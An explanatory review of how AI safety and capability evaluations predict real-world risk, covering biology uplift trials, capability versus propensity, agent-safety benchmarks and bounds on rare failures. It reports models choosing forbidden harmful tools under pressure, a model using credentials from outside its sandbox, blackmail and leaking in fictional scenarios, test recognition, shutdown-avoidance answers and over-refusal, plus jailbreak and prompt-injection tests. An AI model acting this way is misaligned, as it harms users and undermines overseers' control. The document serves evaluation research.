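| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

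The models helped a great deal on written problems. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose closer to 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models beat experts using the internet, who scored 22.2%. AISI found a similar effect on planning, where non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model.

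Even on written tests, a model's own score can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. In an analysis of all five tasks combined, added after seeing the results, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of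 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models probably helped somewhat in the laboratory, but less than they did on written and computer problems. The odds ratio was about 1.8 for growing cells, the laboratory task on which they helped most clearly, compared with 4.16 for the written and computer problems. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks.

Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) also overestimated the laboratory result, forecasting that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. RAND's *Investigating the potential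 use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* similarly found mostly insignificant uplift on complete attacks.

### Why high scores gave little help in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests exaggerate a model's value to beginners because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

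But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI, by contrast, reports that in its internal studies, novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Neither pattern is strong evidence about whether using a model more affects success, since a persistent person might both ask more questions and do better work.

Another explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If novices lack practical skill, written tests measure the wrong component. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience doesn't offer much protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory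 skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 77 participants with access to LLMs, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Their notebooks show that only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method.

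Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of the 56 who had supposedly chosen correctly but 41% of the 29 who actually had. The others might have succeeded less often than 41% even if they had chosen correctly, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure happened before practical skill mattered, and the models' wrong advice contributed to it. These models had scored well on tests of biological knowledge but often failed to give correct advice when beginners asked in their own words.

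The laboratory result may not hold for long, because developers can improve a model's advice much faster than beginners can gain practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, although Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about this judgement. A trial of models from mid-2025 therefore offers weak reassurance about models from late 2026.

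People with basic university training in biology may be more important to study than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may benefit more from models because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but nearly all of their participants had very little such experience.

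### Checking cheap tests against trials

One response is to make the written tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. These tasks seem closer to the target than factual questions, but only a comparison with trial results could show whether they predict uplift better.

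Trials take too long to run for every model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check the written tests that developers run in between.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further and fitting a regression that predicts uplift from scores on several benchmarks:

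U ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Developers would then run full trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. The written tests would serve as ordinary proxy probes, and the trials would supply the target results.

It is difficult to get enough trials to estimate the weights. At two trials a year, ten results would take five years, and by then the early ones would describe obsolete models. Participants in the laboratory trial could also switch freely between models, so the trial gave one result for the whole group of models. METR points out that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place, but measuring each model separately would require many more people.

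The target results are also noisy. Two Anthropic studies of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons gave uplift ratios of 2.1 and 1.5.

### Predicting dangerous tasks from safe ones

Even a perfect trial measures performance on a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one. Success at a harmless laboratory procedure may not predict success at a harmful one, and researchers can't run the harmful one to find out. Vaccaro and colleagues call this the proxy-task problem.

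They propose an index of how similar two tasks are. Experts would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering the thinking it demands, the subjects it draws on, the resources it needs and the kind of risk it involves. A formula would combine the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score, giving more weight to the features that matter most in the field. Researchers would check that uplift on the safe task predicts uplift on similar tasks before using it to draw conclusions about less similar ones.

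As a minimum standard for that check, they suggest an R² above 0.25 on data not used in the fitting. This is a low bar for a safety decision, because a predictor that just reaches it has a typical error only about 13% smaller than that of always guessing the average. The paper's appendix sets an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by about 3%.

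Vaccaro and colleagues make clear that the index is still preliminary. In their worked example, a safe task and a dangerous one have a similarity of 0.78, which gives the safe task an 88% chance of being a valid stand-in. But they assumed the other values in that calculation for illustration, and with those values, a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. The similarity formula also needs correcting because, as written, doubling all the weights halves the similarity, even though the tasks haven't changed.

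Real data could fix both problems, but it would have to come from pairs of tasks that are safe enough to give to volunteers. Applying the index to a dangerous task would therefore still mean assuming that the same relationship holds there.

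## What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of the accurate predictions so far have been of ability. Apollo Research's attempt to predict scheming, which also depends on a model's inclinations, did much worse.

The difference between the two calls for more exact definitions. A model's *capability* on a task is the best success rate it can reach over all the reasonable ways of prompting and equipping it. Its *propensity* for a behaviour is how often it behaves that way in a given situation, although it could do something else. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, turn the second definition into a formula:

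propensity score in context C = scenarios in which the model takes a forbidden action / all scenarios run in context C

A propensity score means little without its context. The score can be very different, for example, when the model has a tight deadline and when it has none.

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers set the model up badly. If a model acts harmfully once, it has some propensity to do so in that situation, but this is weak evidence about how often it would do the same elsewhere.

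Many safety tests mix the two. If a test counts the harmful tasks that a model completes, the result is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. Here are two invented models:

| | Tasks attempted | Attempts that succeed | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Model B | 25% | 80% | 20% |

Both models get the same score on the test. But if the next version of Model A is as skilled as Model B and attempts the tasks as often as Model A does now, it will complete 64% of them. Predicting that result requires knowing whether Model A's current score is low because it lacks skill or because it seldom attempts the tasks.

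### One model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 seem to illustrate the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The two should score about the same on a probe of ordinary programming but differently on a test that requests help with a cyberattack.

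The refusals in this example may not come from the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that in the earlier version 5, Fable's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A refusal test of Fable 5 would therefore have partly measured Opus 4.8, and a hacking probe could have badly understated what the underlying model can do. Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards, but the underlying model has the same capabilities and propensities in both. Testers should state whether they are testing the model or the product built around it.

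Two versions of Mythos are a better example. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that the model also became better at finding software flaws. Both changes happened within five months, although some of the fall in misconduct may be due to the newer model recognising tests more often. A probe of hacking skill would have detected the improvement in skill but not the change in behaviour.

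### Offering a model a forbidden tool

PropensityBench tries to measure propensity separately from ability. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools, one safe and one forbidden, and the agent believes either will complete the task. The instructions explain the harm the forbidden tool would cause. That tool only simulates a dangerous ability and needs no inputs, so a model can choose a tool that would make a dangerous chemical without knowing any chemistry.

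The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error comes from the system behind the tool, not from how the agent called it. The agent then receives 12 messages that put it under growing pressure, for instance from a deadline, a financial loss or the prospect of being replaced. It gets up to 12 turns at each level of pressure. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. Sehwag and colleagues wrote 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gathering resources), and combined each with six kinds of pressure.

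The 12 models tested used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9% once the pressure reached its maximum. Rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sehwag and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' Elo ratings, which Pimpale and colleagues had used as a general capability score, and found a correlation of about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether this links capability with safety or with harmful choices, but either way it would be too weak to be of much use for prediction. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity.

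Twelve models are too few to establish that. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The scenarios are also artificial, since few real workplaces offer a safe tool that always fails alongside a reliable one labelled as forbidden. The percentages are more useful for comparing models than for estimating misconduct in ordinary use.

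### Safety tests that disagree

Benchmarks of single responses suggested that safety is more than one trait, and tests of agents point the same way. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked whether four agent-safety benchmarks can stand in for one another. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, of which 18 had usable results on three of the benchmarks:

- R-Judge has the model read records of what other agents did and label each record safe or unsafe.
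- InjecAgent plants an attacker's instructions in the output of a tool and measures how often the agent ignores them.
- AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each it completes. A lower completion rate means a higher safety score.

The fourth, AgentDojo, had results for only five models. The table ranks some of the 18 models, with 1 as the safest. The R-Judge column uses *specificity*, the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels safe.

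| | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 (tied) | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | 14 | 9 | 17 (tied) |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model on AgentHarm and one of the worst on the other two evaluations. It labelled nearly every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm result may be partly due to low capability, because a harmful task that the agent attempts and fails counts as safe. But low capability can't fully explain the result, since Mistral Nemo scored slightly lower on a science test and was among the least safe models on AgentHarm.

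Across all models with results on both tests, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A shortage of test items is unlikely to explain these low correlations, because when Wang and colleagues split each benchmark in half, the halves ranked the models almost identically. The benchmarks seem to measure different things reliably, which is reasonable given what each was designed to test, but it means a short version of one can't substitute for another.

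R-Judge also shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. Its official score is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and *recall* (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the benchmark. A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid answers scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

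Wang and colleagues nearly reported a false trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Among their first seven models, the two had a rank correlation of −0.64, as if the models that were best at recognising harmless behaviour were also the most willing to do harm, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The results of any behavioural study with a handful of models, including PropensityBench, therefore deserve some suspicion.

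### Capability and conduct in larger groups

The same study measured general knowledge with two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and compared each model's combined score with its success on ordinary customer-service tasks, how often it avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and how well it resisted jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues later repeated the last two comparisons with newer models added. The table gives rank correlations, with the number of models in brackets.

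| Result compared with general knowledge | Original models | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Success on customer-service tasks | 0.60 (20) | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

Among the original 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to be better at customer service and more likely to blackmail or leak. The link with blackmail and leaking mostly disappeared when 19 more models were added, and among those 19 the correlation was 0.07. It is unclear whether newer models differ, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero. Still, a predictor fitted on the first 21 models would have predicted more misbehavior from more capable models, which would have been of little use on the next 19.

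The developer's identity was more informative. Models with similar knowledge scores could behave very differently, and among the more capable ones, the blackmail-and-leak safety score ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. After adjusting for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. These figures are rough because they come from seven developers, some with only three models. Differences in training methods are a plausible explanation, but the study can't establish the cause.

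This suggests a way to make predictions without running any tests, by assuming that a new model will behave like the same company's previous ones. Any behavioural probe ought to beat this method. But the assumption can fail badly. It would have put Mythos 5.2 at around 39% on the sandbox test, an error on the cautious side. If a developer's training had gone wrong, the prediction would err in the other direction and miss the danger.

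### Safety scores that measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) seems to contradict all this. It showed that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. The title is the paper's term for passing off gains in capability as progress in safety. If this result held for every safety test, a developer could skip behavioural probes and use the general score.

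Later studies with more benchmarks suggest that it holds for only some kinds of safety test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that were so easy they didn't separate the models, and four whose rankings depended on how models formatted their answers.

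Scores on ability benchmarks were mostly correlated, and reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests. Scores on safety benchmarks often correlated poorly, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing. Within the groups for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, correlations were frequently near zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues confirmed this with item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted models' answers twice, once with a single level per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate levels should barely improve the predictions.

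| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate levels |
|---|---|
| Two ability benchmarks of the same kind | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks of the same kind | 0.032 |
| A refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, but separate levels helped nearly three times as much for safety benchmarks as for ability benchmarks. The largest gain in the table fits the earlier finding that strict models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Desai and colleagues point out that benchmarks can agree weakly without being bad, since a property like bias may have several unrelated parts.

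Ethics benchmarks, by contrast, tended to correlate more strongly with ability benchmarks than with one another. Privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks also correlated strongly with ability, but more capable models scored worse on them. An ability probe might predict all of these scores quite well.

The bias benchmark BBQ illustrates how a safety score can measure ability. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody could tell from the passage. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies releasing new models often report BBQ accuracy and no other measure of bias,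 so a better score may reflect only better reasoning.

By contrast, OR-Bench, the over-refusal test, correlated more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any group of ability benchmarks. The correlations differed by at least 0.52, so an ability probe would predict OR-Bench scores poorly.

WMDP tests knowledge, so its scores should track ability, and an ability probe is a sensible way to predict them. A close link with ability becomes a defect when someone presents a score like BBQ accuracy as evidence of how a model is inclined to behave.

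The scoring rule and the choice of models also affect whether a benchmark appears to measure ability. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity's was only 0.16. Among their first nine models, though, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, so they could easily have concluded that it measures ability too.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks agreed more when they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model. In a regression that included both factors, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared subject (0.275 against 0.138). A probe may therefore look accurate partly because it shares a scoring format with the target. Testing the probe on a target with a different format would help check for this.

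### Models too weak to be safe or unsafe

Ability also affects safety scores when a model can't give a sensible answer. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small language models on five sets of safety and bias questions. Their graders gave 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything unclear, including gibberish. Unclear answers were so common that reasonable changes in how to count them substantially changed the models' ranking. On the bias benchmark BBQ, one model had almost no correct answers because it kept writing words such as "Okay" instead of choosing a letter, so its score alone would have made it look extremely biased.

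*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in models trained further on multiple-choice science questions. One model began answering safety questions with single characters, and the automated grader labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single character is unlikely to help anyone commit a crime.

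Graders differ in whether they count incompetence as safe (as AgentHarm does), unsafe, or something in between. Frontier models seldom produce gibberish, but they do fail at long harmful tasks, and AgentHarm can count those failures as safe. A simple remedy is to report how often the model refused, how often it tried and failed, and how often it succeeded on each test. The refusal rate is closer to a measure of propensity, and the success rate among attempts is closer to a measure of capability.

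### Asking a model about the rules

Ability probes predict a model's conduct poorly, so a developer might try a quick *behavioural probe* instead. The developer puts the model in a short situation, or just asks it a question, to predict how it will act in a longer situation.

Asking a model a question takes less compute than any other probe. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models in their study whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, and the models correctly said no in over 99% of cases. The same models used the tool in between 10.5% and 79.0% of scenarios. The question was useless as a probe because every model gave nearly the same answer. It was also about the rules rather than the model's own conduct. Asking what the model would do after ten failed attempts and an angry message from its boss might separate models better, though a model may not predict its own conduct accurately.

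Having a model judge other agents doesn't look much better. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks among 18 models. With all 25 eligible models, the correlation was 0.23, so they stopped pursuing it. It had already been close to zero when they scored R-Judge by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records instead of by specificity.

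### Chat refusals as a probe of agents

Refusals in ordinary chat were better predictors, as long as the requests were hard to refuse. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, in which models act as agents, with several tests that need only one reply per prompt. The correlations in the table are adjusted for general knowledge and cover 17 to 19 models.

| Chat test | Rank correlation with AgentHarm safety |
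|---|---|
| Harmful requests, undisguised | 0.24 |
| Harmful requests in one jailbreak template | 0.50 |
| Harmful requests in three jailbreak templates | 0.72 |

The models refused between 83% and 100% of the undisguised requests, so there was little difference between them for a predictor to use. With one jailbreak template, half the models still refused every request. No model had a perfect score when averaged over three templates, and the correlation rose to 0.72, the strongest in the study between a safety benchmark and any other result.

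This is encouraging but limited evidence for a short probe. The correlation's 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues allow for similarities between models from the same company. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had been very safe, the correlation would have dropped to 0.46, with an interval that includes zero. Nobody fitted a predictor and tested it on held-out models. AgentHarm is also fairly short, with 44 tasks, so predicting its results saves much less time than predicting those of an evaluation that takes weeks.

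The link was also narrow. Both tests measure whether a model obeys a user who wants something harmful. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation was only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, which are harms a model does on its own initiative. A jailbreak probe may therefore predict misuse reasonably well but misalignment poorly. Oddly, refusing undisguised harmful requests correlated at 0.47 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, just short of statistical significance. With so many comparisons on so few models, that could easily be chance.

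### Short runs with an agent

A shortened version of the same situation matches the target more closely. PropensityBench contains a natural example, because each run begins with up to 12 turns without pressure, while a full run can last 156. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each one used the forbidden tool. In the last column, the tool has a harmless-sounding name, but the instructions still forbid it and describe the same harm.

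| | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

Across all 12 models, the scores with and without pressure have a rank correlation of 0.64. This overstates how well the probe predicts behavior under pressure, because a model that uses the forbidden tool before any pressure automatically counts as having used it by the end. Among scenarios that a model got through safely without pressure, the correlation between its no-pressure score and later failures is about 0.41. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have looked equally safe on a probe without pressure, but under pressure one of them used the forbidden tool six times as often as the other.

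Changing the tool's name, by contrast, hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the last two columns over all 12 models. But it raised the average score from 46.9% to 64.2% and nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score. A developer who tested only tools with alarming names would have ranked the models roughly correctly but badly underestimated how often some of them would do harm.

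The probe should therefore include the pressure, but it may not need all 12 levels. When models failed, they did so on average between the second and third levels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly reached its final failure rate by the fourth. Stopping after the fourth level would save most of the turns but miss many of the failures of GPT-4o, which failed at an average level of 5.8 and looked almost as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 before the pressure began.

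## Failures too rare for a short probe

PropensityBench puts models under enough pressure that misconduct shows up in a few dozen runs. Other failures are much rarer, such as the one serious flag per 1,600 coding tasks in OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra. For these, the purpose of the safety evaluation matters, because a probe can be good for comparing a model with others on average but useless for determining whether the model ever does the dangerous thing.

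Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they took one reply built from the model's most likely token at every step, then drew 10,000 random replies. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
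|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Ranking the five models by single replies gave almost the right order, with one tie. But for Olmo 3, only one of these replies was harmful, while 56 requests eventually led to a harmful reply.

Some of the increase could come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe replies. Olmo 3's low figure suggests this grader made such errors less often than that, so they probably don't explain most of the increase for the Llama models.

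### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests, and testers draw *n* of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Medicine has used such bounds for decades. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, Eypasch and colleagues recommended in 1995 that doctors report an upper bound for complications that haven't yet occurred.

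The last column below applies the exact bound to a model that answers a million requests a day.

| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact bound | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% | 393,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 600 |

These are the highest failure rates that remain plausible after a test with no failures, and the true rate could be zero. Six prompts were enough to rank models on AIR-Bench with a correlation of 0.91, but six safe replies to random prompts would be compatible with hundreds of thousands of failures a day. Even 5,000 trials without a failure, nearly the whole of AIR-Bench, would be compatible with 600 a day. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one a day.

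A benchmark run with no failures can give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how likely such a result would be under two possible failure rates. If a tester initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, 520 prompts without a failure reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces it only to 44%.

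All this arithmetic assumes independent trials. Running one task 100 times bounds the failure rate only on that task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that near-zero results in developers' reports were often counts of different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. A bare "0%" is even harder to interpret, because it could mean 0 failures in 10 trials or 2 in 5,000.

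Testing safeguards one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a harmful request has to get past two filters, and each filter has stopped 1,000 test attacks without a failure. If the filters fail independently, multiplying their bounds of 3/1,000 gives about one failure in 110,000. But the same attack may get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from 2020 that allows for this and depends only on the total number of tests. With 2,000 tests, the bound is 3/2,000, or about one in 670.

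A better option is to make the failure more likely to appear if the model is capable of it. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a benchmark that compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur's percentages are invented, though, and testers seldom know them for a real campaign. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model is uninformative, however high its success rate.

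### How choosing questions hides rare failures

The rule of three applies to random samples. Many subset probes instead use questions that researchers selected because they separate models well, which can make rare failures even harder to find.

Before building fixed subsets in their six-benchmark study, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded every question whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. The variance is q(1 − q), where *q* is the share of models that responded safely. Even with 82 models, the most in the study, a single model that disagrees with the rest gives a variance of 1/82 × 81/82 = 0.012, which is enough to keep the question. So the rule removed only questions on which all the models agreed.

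The next step also makes nearly unanimous questions less likely to be chosen. One of the study's methods ranks questions by entropy, which is highest when half the models respond safely and half don't. A question on which one model out of 77 disagrees has a tenth of the maximum entropy, so this method would rarely select it for a short probe. There may be many such questions, since 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark.

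Leaving these questions out does little harm to the ranking of earlier models, but it means the probe can miss a failure that first appears in a new model.

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts, every calibration model handled the same 400 safely, but a new model responds dangerously to four of them. A random probe of 100 prompts has only a 34% chance of including at least one of the four. A probe of 100 prompts selected from the other 600 has no chance, even though it may rank the new model well. A developer could reduce this risk by adding random prompts from the 400. Adding 100 of them would give a 69% chance of including at least one of the four.

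### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of requests. They measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that produces the behaviour in 1 of 10,000 replies has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, so a single reply to it would almost certainly look safe.

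The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel distribution and proceed as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
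2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of *n* requests, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, the ten highest scores run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level.

| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability | Source |
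|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

From one in 100 to one in 1,000, the probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Extending the straight line means shrinking the exponent by another third with each further tenfold step. The worst of a million requests would then have about a 6.5% chance of producing the behaviour, although no request in the test had more than a 0.01% chance.

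Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and the base models behind them, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They also forecast how many requests would exceed a given elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one harmful reply among up to 500,000 requests. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

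| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it tended to err on the cautious side.

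The method also worked on a simple test of propensity. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as telling it to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the sample made the bad answer the likelier one, the method's forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The advantage is small, and multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does.

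### When the forecast is too low

The method relies on two strong assumptions: that the line stays straight far beyond the measured points, and that the small sample includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures.

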